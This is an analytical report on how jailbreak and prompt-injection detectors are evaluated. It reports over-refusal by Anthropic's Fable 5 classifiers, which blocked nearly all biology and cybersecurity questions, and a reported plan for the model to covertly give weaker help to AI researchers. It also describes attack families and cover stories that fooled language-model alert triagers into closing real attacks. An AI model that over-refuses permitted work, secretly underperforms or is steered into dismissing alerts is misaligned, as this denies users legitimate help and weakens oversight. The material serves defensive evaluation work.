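The researchers ran all five detectors on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used published jailbreak prompts from twelve families and did not adapt them to the detectors. They counted every jailbreak prompt as an attack, whether or not the model would have complied. Thresholds set on curated prompts produced more false alarms than intended on real users' prompts, so the researchers set the thresholds used here on real users' prompts and held back 500 others to measure the false-alarm rate. These are the averages across the twelve families on Llama-3.

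| Detector | Mean AUROC | Detection at 1% target | Detection at 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

The highest AUROC for any internal detector on any of the four models, 0.962, and the highest detection rate, 41.6%, belong to different detectors. MTK ranks prompts far better than windowed perplexity does, but at the 1% target it catches barely more attacks, and on Llama-2 it catches fewer (12.5% against 17.1%). Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using such results to rank the detectors, because they had to adapt HiddenDetect, and GradSafe on three of the models. Those adaptations don't affect the gap between MTK's AUROC and its detection rate, because MTK ran as its developers released it.

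### Why a high AUROC can go with few detections

The gaps are largest for SAA, a family of attacks that wrap a harmful request in a template and add an optimised string of characters. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA but caught only 11.4% of the prompts at the 5% false-alarm target. When the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose from 11.4% to 100%.

The lower threshold flagged 38 of the 500 harmless prompts, and the higher one flagged 27. Eleven harmless prompts and 443 of the 500 SAA prompts scored between the two thresholds. Most of the SAA prompts therefore scored in a narrow band just below the 27 highest-scoring harmless prompts.

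AUROC is also the average, over all attacks, of the share of harmless items that score below each attack. The SAA prompts in the band each scored higher than 92.4% to 94.6% of the harmless prompts, so the average must be close to 0.94. But an attack must score higher than about 95% of harmless prompts to be detected at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the prompts in the band fall just short. If all attacks scored at the 94th percentile of harmless traffic, AUROC would be 0.94 and detection at a 5% false-alarm rate would be zero.

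People who expect more from an AUROC of 0.94 may be picturing two bell curves. If attack scores and harmless scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their means lie d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and TPR = Φ(d − z).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value it exceeds with probability equal to the false-alarm rate (1.64 for 5%, 2.33 for 1%). An AUROC of 0.942 gives d = 2.22 and a detection rate of 72% at 5% false alarms, more than six times MTK's rate. Tehabsim and colleagues made a similar comparison and attributed the shortfall to how the family's scores were positioned and concentrated relative to the threshold.

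The released SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, which might explain why their scores cluster. To test this, the researchers combined 850 different harmful requests with the SAA template and its strings. MTK's detection rate on Llama-2 stayed at 11.2%. Removing the strings raised the detection rate to 93.5%, but raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.979.

A band this narrow also makes the measured detection rate sensitive to the sample of harmless prompts, because a slightly different sample could move the threshold across the band. Tehabsim and colleagues describe the Llama-2 result as sensitive in this way. On Llama-3, where MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but caught 0.2%, they call the low detection rate stable.

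### A guardrail with no detections at 1%

A similar jump appears in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, which documents a guardrail for agents. The guardrail uses a language model to check whether each tool call or tool result fits the user's request. If the user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire money to someone, the guardrail should raise an alert. The model returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the threshold for an alert. OpenAI tested six models on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of which contained actions or data that did not fit the request. Five models caught between 98.6% and 99.8% of the bad cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The smallest, gpt-4.1-nano, caught none at that rate, although its AUROC was 0.943.

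OpenAI also gives the model's precision at three detection rates. Because half the test set was attacks, we can calculate the false-alarm rates from these figures. At 80% detection, precision was 98.2%, or about 7 false alarms among 500 harmless conversations, a rate of 1.5%. The false-alarm rate was about 17% at 90% detection and about 42% at 95%. Detection therefore rose from zero at a 1% false-alarm rate to 80% at about 1.5%. One possible cause is that the model wrote the same high confidence for most attacks and a few harmless conversations, so no threshold could separate them.

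At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the 98.2% precision would fall to about 5%.

Another version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* uses a test set with 1,486 attacks and only 97 harmless conversations. Three of four models caught no attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, despite AUROCs between 0.954 and 0.987. One false alarm in 97 is a rate of 1.03%, so this figure is the share of attacks caught before the first false alarm. The default model, gpt-4.1-mini, caught at least 95% of attacks at a threshold that, judging by its precision, allowed two false alarms. One or two unusual conversations therefore separate an excellent result from a zero. The set has too few harmless conversations to support any claim about a 1% false-alarm rate, let alone 0.1%.

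### PromptShield below 1%

Jacob and colleagues designed PromptShield's tests for lower false-alarm rates. PromptShield is both a benchmark and a family of detectors fine-tuned on it. The harmless data include ordinary chats as well as application prompts, because a provider's detector would see both. The researchers trained the detectors on 20,000 items and tested them on about 24,000 from other datasets, with different phrases introducing the injections.

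Their main detector, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had an AUROC of 0.998. It caught 94.8% of injections at 1% false alarms, 87.8% at 0.5%, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. The last figure depends on at most a dozen harmless items. Meta's first Prompt Guard had the highest AUROC among the earlier detectors, 0.874, but caught only 12.8% at a 1% false-alarm rate. InjecGuard had a lower AUROC, 0.765, but caught 20.4% at the same rate. The researchers had to raise Prompt Guard's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99988 to lower its false-alarm rate from 2.9% to about 1%. Meta had reported 71% detection at 1% false alarms on its own test data.

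The next table compares measured detection rates with those that the two-bell-curve formula would predict from AUROC alone.

| Detector and test | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Measured detection | Predicted from AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK on SAA, Llama-2 (Tehabsim and colleagues) | 0.942 | 5% | 11.4% | 72% |
| gpt-4.1-nano (OpenAI) | 0.943 | 1% | 0% | 46% |
| Prompt Guard (Jacob and colleagues) | 0.874 | 1% | 12.8% | 24% |
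| InjecGuard (Jacob and colleagues) | 0.765 | 1% | 20.4% | 10% |
| PromptShield (Jacob and colleagues) | 0.998 | 1% | 94.8% | 96% |
| PromptShield (Jacob and colleagues) | 0.998 | 0.1% | 65.3% | 84% |

The prediction is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so no fixed correction can convert an AUROC into a detection rate. PromptShield's detection rate is close to the prediction at a 1% false-alarm rate but falls below it at 0.1%, which suggests that a few harmless items score much higher than they would under a bell curve.

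Even the detection rate at 1% false alarms can rank detectors wrongly for an operator with a stricter target. Jacob and colleagues trained versions of PromptShield on smaller models. The version built on FLAN-T5-base (223 million parameters) caught 70.7% of attacks at 1% false alarms, against 55.6% for the one built on FLAN-T5-large (751 million). At 0.1% false alarms, the larger model caught more, 40.6% against 34.7%. The two curves cross somewhere between 0.5% and 0.1%.

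### Results for each attack family

At a given threshold, a detector has one false-alarm rate but a separate detection rate for each attack family, because harmless items belong to no family. An average over families depends on which ones the researchers included, but an attacker can choose just the one that works. At a 5% false-alarm target, MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 was 57.0%. It caught 96.3% of jailbreaks collected from real users but only 3.4% of requests in Zulu, even though its AUROC for the Zulu prompts was 0.902.

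Such gaps were common. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for families of at least 50 prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20% at the 5% target. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one such family. Without SAA, 9 still did, mostly because of Zulu. A detector's weak spots also varied by model. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt but only 10.8% of those from AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreak templates.

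A breakdown also shows how a detector failed. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA was 0.090, so a random harmless prompt scored above a random attack about nine times in ten, and changing the threshold would not help. MTK generally ranked SAA prompts above harmless ones, but their scores fell just short of the threshold. Windowed perplexity, the baseline with the poor average, caught all SAA prompts at the 1% target on three of the four models because SAA's character strings are so improbable as text. It did much worse on fluent jailbreaks, so it could complement an internal detector but not replace one.

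Improving detection of one attack family can reduce detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts shaped like SAA attacks and recalibrated the threshold. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average over the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. An average over all twelve would have shown only a three-point rise, hiding both changes. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

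Liu found similar gaps for prompt injection on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and coding answers. Each detector had a 1% false-alarm rate. A small classifier named Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that change how the assistant answers the user's question but 16% of one kind of code attack. A general-purpose model that Liu asked for a verdict caught 61% of those code attacks and 1% of the answer-changing injections. The injections hardest to catch told the assistant to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector 39%, and the others at most 20%.

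PIGuard led because its developers had trained it on BIPIA inputs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 95.1% of attacks on the whole of BIPIA but 2.1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Detection rates therefore need to be broken down by source as well as by attack type, and AUROC can't replace them here either. When Liu gave Sheltron the user's request as extra input, its AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

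A dataset needs both attacks and harmless text to produce a ROC curve. *When Benchmarks Lie* uses 17 datasets for its main comparison, of which six contain only attacks and five only harmless text. An all-attack dataset has no false-alarm rate, so researchers must pair it with harmless text from elsewhere. A detector can then score well by recognising differences in style between the datasets. To limit this, *When Benchmarks Lie* also tests classifiers on datasets left out of their training.

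### Thresholds tuned to the test set

When researchers report a detector's results by test set, choosing a new threshold for each one overstates its performance, because harmless text differs between test sets. Suppose harmless emails rarely score above 0.3 and harmless code rarely above 0.9. With separate thresholds, the detector catches email attacks that score 0.5. If both kinds of text arrive in one stream, a single threshold has to be near 0.9, and the detector misses those attacks. Separate thresholds are legitimate only if the operator can tell the kinds of text apart in use and sets the thresholds in advance.

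Goehausen and Sousa identify this practice as a systematic weakness of published evaluations. With a single threshold for all 16 benchmarks, their detector had an F1 of 80.2% on BIPIA, behind the best competitor's 88.0%. Tuning the threshold to BIPIA alone raised its F1 to 91.9% and put it ahead. On a benchmark of role-play prompts, tuning raised F1 from 74.6% to 83.6%. They call the tuned comparisons double-dipping because the same items are used to choose the threshold and to measure the result.

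Goehausen and Sousa have a commercial interest in the outcome, and their results table is selective. It compares a tuned figure with the best competitor only where tuning improved their detector's score, and omits the line where tuning would have lowered it. By one description in the paper, they also searched for their single threshold using predictions for the same benchmark items that the headline results cover, so the threshold would not be independent of those results.

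Changing only the threshold can have a large effect. *GuardNet* (2026), which combines several small neural networks, raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.92 by moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65. *GuardNet* adds that gains on data the developers have already seen may overstate performance on new data.

Even careful studies have chosen thresholds on their evaluation data. Jacob and colleagues did so for PromptShield and wrote that they should have used separate validation data. Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless items he used for evaluation, and says this favours the detectors. His low detection rates are therefore more reliable than his high ones. PIGuard caught 2.1% of AgentDojo's injections even with a threshold fitted to that benchmark, so an operator who had to choose the threshold beforehand could hardly expect to catch more at the same false-alarm rate.

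Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds on one group of prompts and measured the false-alarm rate on another, and the measured rates missed the targets somewhat. At the 1% target, MTK's measured rate was 0.6% on Llama-3 and 2.0% on Vicuna. MTK caught 17.4% of attacks on Llama-3 and 36.9% on Vicuna, but part of that difference may come from the looser threshold on Vicuna. Readers can see this only because the researchers reported the measured false-alarm rate beside each detection rate.

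## Choosing how many false alarms to accept

An operator who has a detector's ROC curve still has to pick a point on it. The operator can assign a loss to each kind of error and choose the point with the lowest expected loss, or start from the number of alerts that reviewers can handle, or the number of harmless users the operator is willing to disturb, and work back to a false-alarm rate.

### Pricing the two errors

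Suppose that an item with a certain score has probability p of being an attack. An alert is worth raising if

p × cost of a missed attack > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

The cost of a missed attack here means the loss that an alert would have prevented. The probability p depends on the base rate and on the likelihood ratio of the score, which is how many times more probable that score is for an attack than for a harmless item. By Bayes' rule, p / (1 − p) equals base rate / (1 − base rate) times the likelihood ratio, so the operator should raise an alert when

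likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack).

The right-hand side is also the slope of the ROC curve at the point with the lowest total cost. When the threshold drops slightly, the increase in the detection rate divided by the increase in the false-alarm rate is the slope of the curve, which equals the likelihood ratio of the scores just passed. The operator should keep lowering the threshold until the slope falls to the value on the right-hand side. This works if higher scores always mean higher likelihood ratios. If the curve has a sudden jump, as MTK's does for SAA jailbreaks, it is safer to compare total costs at each point.

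The next table gives an example, PromptShield's detection rates at four false-alarm rates. Suppose one item in 10,000 is an attack, a false alarm costs $5 of a reviewer's time and a missed attack costs $500. The right-hand side is 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100. The average slope of the curve is 950 up to a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, 356 from there to 0.1%, 56 from 0.1% to 0.5%, and 14 from 0.5% to 1%. The slope drops below 100 after 0.1%, so 0.1% is the best of the four rates.

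The table gives the total cost of errors per million items. The last two columns show what happens if attacks are ten times more or less common than the operator assumed. A tenfold error in the cost of a miss has practically the same effect, because only the product of that cost and the attack rate matters when attacks are rare.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Cost as assumed | Ten times more attacks | Ten times fewer attacks |
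|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 0% | $50,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | $28,700 | $265,000 | $5,100 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | $22,300 | $178,500 | $6,700 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | $31,100 | $86,000 | $25,600 |
| 1% | 94.8% | $52,600 | $76,000 | $50,300 |

Under the original assumptions, a false-alarm rate of 1% costs more than having no detector. With ten times more attacks, it is the best of the five choices, and with ten times fewer, the operator does best to raise no alerts. Keeping the 0.1% threshold wastes about $100,000 if there are ten times more attacks and less than $2,000 if there are ten times fewer. If the operator considers all three columns equally likely, a rate of 0.5% has the lowest average cost, about $47,600. The cost of missed attacks is proportional to the product of base rate and harm, while the cost of false alarms hardly depends on it. An operator who is unsure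 of that product should therefore use the average of its plausible values, which the worst cases dominate, rather than its most likely value.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 6% of alerts are real attacks. Reviewing the alerts is still worthwhile because a missed attack is as bad as 100 false alarms.

### Working back from a budget

Costs are often harder to estimate than capacity. If attacks are rare, a limit on alerts converts directly into a rate:

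FPR ≈ false alarms accepted per day / harmless items per day.

Four reviewers who each handle 72 alerts a day can read 288. For a service with ten million prompts a day, that allows a false-alarm rate of about 0.003% per prompt. An operator can also set the rate from the number of users it is willing to block wrongly. If it accepts 100 wrongly blocked users per million per day, and each user sends 20 prompts a day, the rate per prompt must stay below 0.0005% when every false alarm affects a different user. The rate can be higher if the false alarms fall on the same few people.

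The security company CrowdStrike set its thresholds this way for a detector of intruders who query a company's directory of users and computers. Administrators send the same kinds of query for legitimate reasons. Drew, Zinar and colleagues (2026), in *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision*, describe three settings:

- "Low" catches as many attacks as possible with, on average, less than one false positive per customer per day.
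- "Medium" does the same with a limit of 0.5.
- "High" has the lowest false-alarm rate that still catches at least 30% of attacks.

They chose these limits to avoid wearing out customers, who lose confidence in a detector that is often wrong. Their data covered about 6 billion queries from 367 customers over 90 days, or about 182,000 per customer per day. A filter removed queries that were common at that customer and left 1.3 million, about 39 per customer per day. One false alarm a day is therefore about 2.5% of the queries that the classifier scores, but only 5.5 in a million of all queries. Most of the reduction in false alarms comes from the filter, though it also drops any malicious query that is common at that customer.

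The limit is an average over customers, so a customer with ten times the usual traffic would get ten times as many false alarms at the same rate. The classifier's detection rate, up to 65% on held-out data, also depends on automatic labels. The company counted an unusual query as malicious if the same user triggered a trusted alarm within an hour of it.

A fixed daily budget of false alarms becomes stricter as traffic grows. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's computer systems and measured the share of attacks that each detection method found within such a budget. A set of fixed patterns found 73% of attacks with 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% within a budget of 100. The best method, which combined weak signals about linked users and devices, found 65% within a budget of one. When people and traffic were multiplied by ten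 and the budget was kept at ten false alarms a day, the share found by one method that combined signals fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack had to outrank ten times as much harmless activity.

A detector can exceed its false-alarm budget even when its threshold was chosen to meet that budget. Canale set thresholds on three simulated worlds for a budget of ten false alarms a day, then applied them to seven other worlds. The combined methods averaged between 8.7 and 11.0 false alarms a day, but each exceeded ten in two to four of the seven worlds.

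An operator can use the cost rule to check whether a budget is sensible. Suppose review capacity limits the PromptShield operator to a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, with attacks at one in 10,000. The slopes on either side of that point are 950 and 356, so this rate minimizes cost only if a missed attack costs between about 11 and 28 times as much as a false alarm. An operator who believes a miss costs 100 times as much should hire more reviewers or make each review cheaper.

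### A threshold for each response

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the alert sets off. A line in a log costs almost nothing, but a wrongful ban can lose a customer for good. One detector can therefore have several thresholds, each triggering a harsher response than the last. The next table uses invented prices for an attack that would do $500 of damage. A ban prevents more than $500 of damage because it also stops the account's later attacks.

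| Response | Cost if harmless | Damage prevented if an attack | Beats no response above | Beats the milder response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user to confirm | $0.05 | $250 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Answer with a weaker model | $1 | $400 | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| Block the request | $20 | $500 | 3.8% | 16% |
| Ban the account | $20,000 | $5,000 | 80% | 82% |

The percentages are probabilities of an attack, so they apply only to scores that are well calibrated as probabilities. If blocking were the only response, it would be worthwhile from 3.8%. With a weaker model available, blocking is worthwhile only from 16%, since the weaker model prevents most of the damage and a false alarm does a twentieth as much harm. Logging is worthwhile at almost any probability, including those below the first row, provided that somebody uses the logs. The threshold for sending an item to a slower, more accurate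 second check should also be low, because the user may notice only a delay.

Anthropic's response to a flagged request depends on the kind of request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a flagged request to write an exploit (code that attacks a software flaw) goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning gets no answer. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged request to Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface returns a reason for the refusal instead of an answer, unless the developer has set up a fallback.

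Some of Anthropic's arrangements fit the cost rule closely. Security teams and life-science organisations can apply for looser safeguards. Vetting lowers the base rate of misuse in their traffic, so a given score is less likely to indicate misuse. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company also charges for requests that the biology, distillation or AI-development classifier stops before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Those three classifiers had the lowest false-positive rates in September 2026. Requests that the cybersecurity classifier stops before any output are free.

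### What frequent false alarms do to people

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every real attack the detector flags. They may miss some because of alert fatigue, which is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, or the cry-wolf effect, which is the habit of distrusting an alarm that has often been false. For example, PromptShield produces about 1,100 alerts per million items at a 0.1% false-alarm rate and about 5,100 at a 0.5% rate. If reviewers recognised 95% of the flagged attacks at the 0.1% rate but only 60% at the 0.5% rate, they would stop 62 of every 100 attacks at the lower rate and 53 at the higher one, even though the detector flags more attacks at the higher rate.

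Analysts in companies' security operations centres, who examine alerts from many detectors, face this kind of load. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) write in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that these analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real intrusions. Many of the rest are benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. The analyst has to check that context before closing the alert, so even an obvious false alarm takes time.

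Researchers have built tools to measure the effect under controlled conditions. *Cry Wolf* (Roden, 2020) presents a web application that shows people alarms and asks them to judge each one true or false. Its 73 alarms concern "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins. Roden used it in an experiment on how the false-alarm rate affects these judgements, and many of the alarms separated strong participants from weak ones. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks into the work of a security centre. Its test compares two configurations of one centre that differ only in the number of irrelevant alerts. The researchers predicted that fewer irrelevant alerts would help analysts notice attacks but would not help them investigate the attacks they noticed. An operator of an attack detector could also plant known attacks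 in the review queue and use the measured results to replace the invented 95% and 60% above.

Users of coding agents, which write and run software on a person's computer, face a similar stream of warnings when the agent asks permission to act. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called YOLO mode. Some accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt contained too little information, for example because it showed a routine-looking command that ran a hidden script. Reports of trouble leave out sessions where nothing went wrong, so these figures show how approval fails but not how often.

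In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Users may therefore approve some actions out of habit or haste. A system that used past approvals to decide which actions to stop asking about would be learning partly from these careless approvals.

Experienced users still seem to pay attention, however. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. If so, prompting them to approve every command would be a poor use of their attention.

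*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways to reduce the load of approval prompts on users. Approving a whole plan replaces many prompts with one, and "always allow" buttons cut prompts but silently widen what the agent may do. Asking only about risky actions was the only approach that promised both few prompts and high security, but the paper found no product using it as of May 2026. This approach amounts to running an attack detector on the agent's actions, with a threshold low enough to catch attacks and high enough that users still read the prompts.

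### Language models as first reviewers

If people cannot read every alert, a language model might read them first and close the false ones. The model is then a second detector, and its worst error is closing an alert about a real attack, because people may never see that alert.

Canale measured this in the simulated company. Over a day and a half, the detection methods raised 114 alerts, 49 of them false, and detected 39 attacks. When Gemini 4, a Google model, was allowed to close alerts, it removed about 44 of the 49 false alerts, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. A smaller Gemini model removed about 45 false alerts and lost 17 attacks. By the cost rule, that trade is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than about three or four times as bad as a false alarm, which few security teams would accept.

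An attacker can increase the losses by writing a cover story into a field that the model reads, such as a claim that engineers have authorised a debugging program. Commands such as "classify as benign" rarely worked. When Canale let an attacker try up to eight stories and see only the verdicts, the smaller model closed 56% of the alerts it had previously kept open, and Gemini 4 closed 17%.

Canale addressed this by limiting in advance which alerts the model could close. A fixed policy sent every alert with a high risk score straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only when it stated high confidence. Over three simulated periods, the detection methods found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's answer, and Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 while cutting false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulated periods,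 it missed four attacks. The simulation records every system's logs perfectly, which favours this approach.

Training can also give the wrong weights to missed attacks and false alarms. Canale trained a small model with rewards of 1 for closing a false alarm, 0 for sending one to an analyst, −1 for closing an attack and 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst. Under these rewards, closing an alert earns a higher expected reward whenever the probability of an attack is below 40%, so a missed attack counts as only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The original model closed 36% of alerts about attack types missing from its training data. After reinforcement learning, it closed between 43% and 86% of them in all six runs. Canale thinks the rewards are a likely explanation but could not confirm it, and a fivefold penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

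Tsegai and colleagues found similar losses in a different setting. They replayed four days of recorded computer activity that included a staged attack. They gave language models tools to search the logs and 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Five common ways of organising the model's reasoning missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. When a search returned no records, the models tended to treat that as evidence that the alert was harmless, and in those cases four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse. One method that did this corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

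In the researchers' own system, AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and decides, a second challenges the decision without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges the dispute. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Since 18.0% of all alerts were attacks, few of those passed on were false alarms. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that never fired on harmless activity in this sample. Passing on every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms and no language model. The result is therefore weak evidence that AIDA can judge alerts from rules that fire on both attacks and harmless activity.

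Models do better in tests that give them the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 real attacks among 100 alerts and cleared 46 of the 50 false ones. The weaker GPT-4o-mini cleared 32. At Sonnet's rates, a queue of 100 alerts with one real attack would shrink to about nine alerts. Tsegai and colleagues note that the benchmark used, SIABench, supplies a selected recording of network traffic with each alert, so the model doesn't have to decide where to look. Their own tests suggest that much of the failure happens while the model is searching for evidence.

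### The Claude Fable 5 classifiers

Anthropic had to weigh false alarms against misses when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model's classifiers are similar to attack detectors, but they mainly look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and for attempts to copy the model, whether or not the user tries a jailbreak. Anthropic tuned them conservatively and expected them to flag some harmless requests. At launch, it routed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, told the user, and stated that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

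The 5% is the share of sessions flagged, and the share of queries flagged could be much lower. If every session had 20 queries and alerts occurred at random, flagging 5% of sessions would correspond to flagging about 0.26% of queries. If instead half the queries in each flagged session raised alerts, as might happen with people who ask about biology all day, the rate per query would be 2.5%. According to Anthropic's help page, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch until the user changes it back, so one alert can affect many later answers.

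The false alarms also affected some users much more than the average suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from independent testers. Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in one general index and refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long agent work. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut the model's score from 93.2% to 55.6%. These results are compatible with the 5% figure because the tests contain far more science than ordinary traffic, but a biologist would have seen rates much closer to the testers'. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because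 of the interventions.

Anthropic's defence follows the logic of the cost rule. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the cybersecurity classifiers block on purpose. A false alarm also does less harm when the request falls back to a weaker model than when it is refused, which justifies a lower threshold. Neither page gives a figure for the harm from a miss or the base rate of misuse, so outsiders can't check whether the margin is the right size.

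One safeguard in Anthropic's Fable 5 drew anger even though Anthropic estimated that it would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The original system card, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), said the model would covertly give less effective help with requests about developing advanced language models, without notifying users or switching them to another model. Two days after launch, Anthropic apologised and promised a visible fallback. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation that visible safeguards invite probing and take time to make robust, whereas hidden ones can be narrower, with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff". Hiding the response had made each false alarm more harmful, because users who received worse answers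 could neither notice the mistake nor appeal, and all other users had reason to wonder whether they were affected too.

The next change increased false alarms. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. This kind of miss did little direct harm by Anthropic's account, but this one cost the company more than two weeks of sales of its newest model.

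On 7 August, Anthropic announced that a retrained biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten the rules that define forbidden content, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and used them to produce new training data. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the 85% as a reduction in alerts on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That is a narrower group, so the two statements may not describe the same measurement. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research but gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better ROC curve and how much from a higher threshold on the old one.

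With Fable 5.1, cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session also fell by about 60% on average. Part of that reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Flagging a request for such a search had counted as a correct alert in June but now counted as a false alarm, so a classifier that still flagged these requests would have had a higher false-alarm rate even if its scores had not changed.

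## Getting labels for benign and attack traffic

A detector's measured error rates are only as accurate as the labels used to compute them. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires items known to be harmless, and measuring the detection rate requires known attacks. Each source of harmless items or attacks distorts the result in its own way.

### Where the examples come from

Curated instruction sets, which are written or selected for training models, are convenient because almost all their requests are harmless, but real users write less neatly. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from one such set, Dolly, to set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users, MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model. Equally small calibration samples from ToxicChat gave lower rates, so the small size of the Dolly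 sample was not the cause.

Logged chats such as ToxicChat and WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, are closer to a chatbot's traffic, but they need to be labeled. An automatic process assigned WildChat's harmless labels. Chats also provide little information about what an agent reads. In Liu's tests, a ProtectAI detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service agents.

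Researchers can be certain of the labels on synthetic data because they control how the text is produced. Liu replayed τ-bench's correct tool calls without a language model and obtained 1,533 outputs that could not contain an attack. To make attacks, he planted an instruction in the data, repeated the calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the planted text would have missed cases in AgentDojo, which breaks long lines differently when it formats an output. However, simulated records lack the clutter of real web pages, and Liu expects the rates to differ in real use.

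Red-team attacks come from people who try to break a system, often in contests. HiddenLayer, a security company with its own injection detector, advises against using several collections of these attacks. HackAPrompt has 602,000 unlabelled rows, many of which try to make a model print "I have been PWNED", so a detector tuned on them may learn to spot that contest's entries. HiddenLayer also warns that public attacks go stale because developers train on them, which makes detection rates on them look too high. To check the collections' quality, it sent samples to three language models, which refused HackAPrompt's attacks less often than those in better collections. That is weak evidence of poor quality because, as HiddenLayer concedes, the strongest attacks also draw few refusals.

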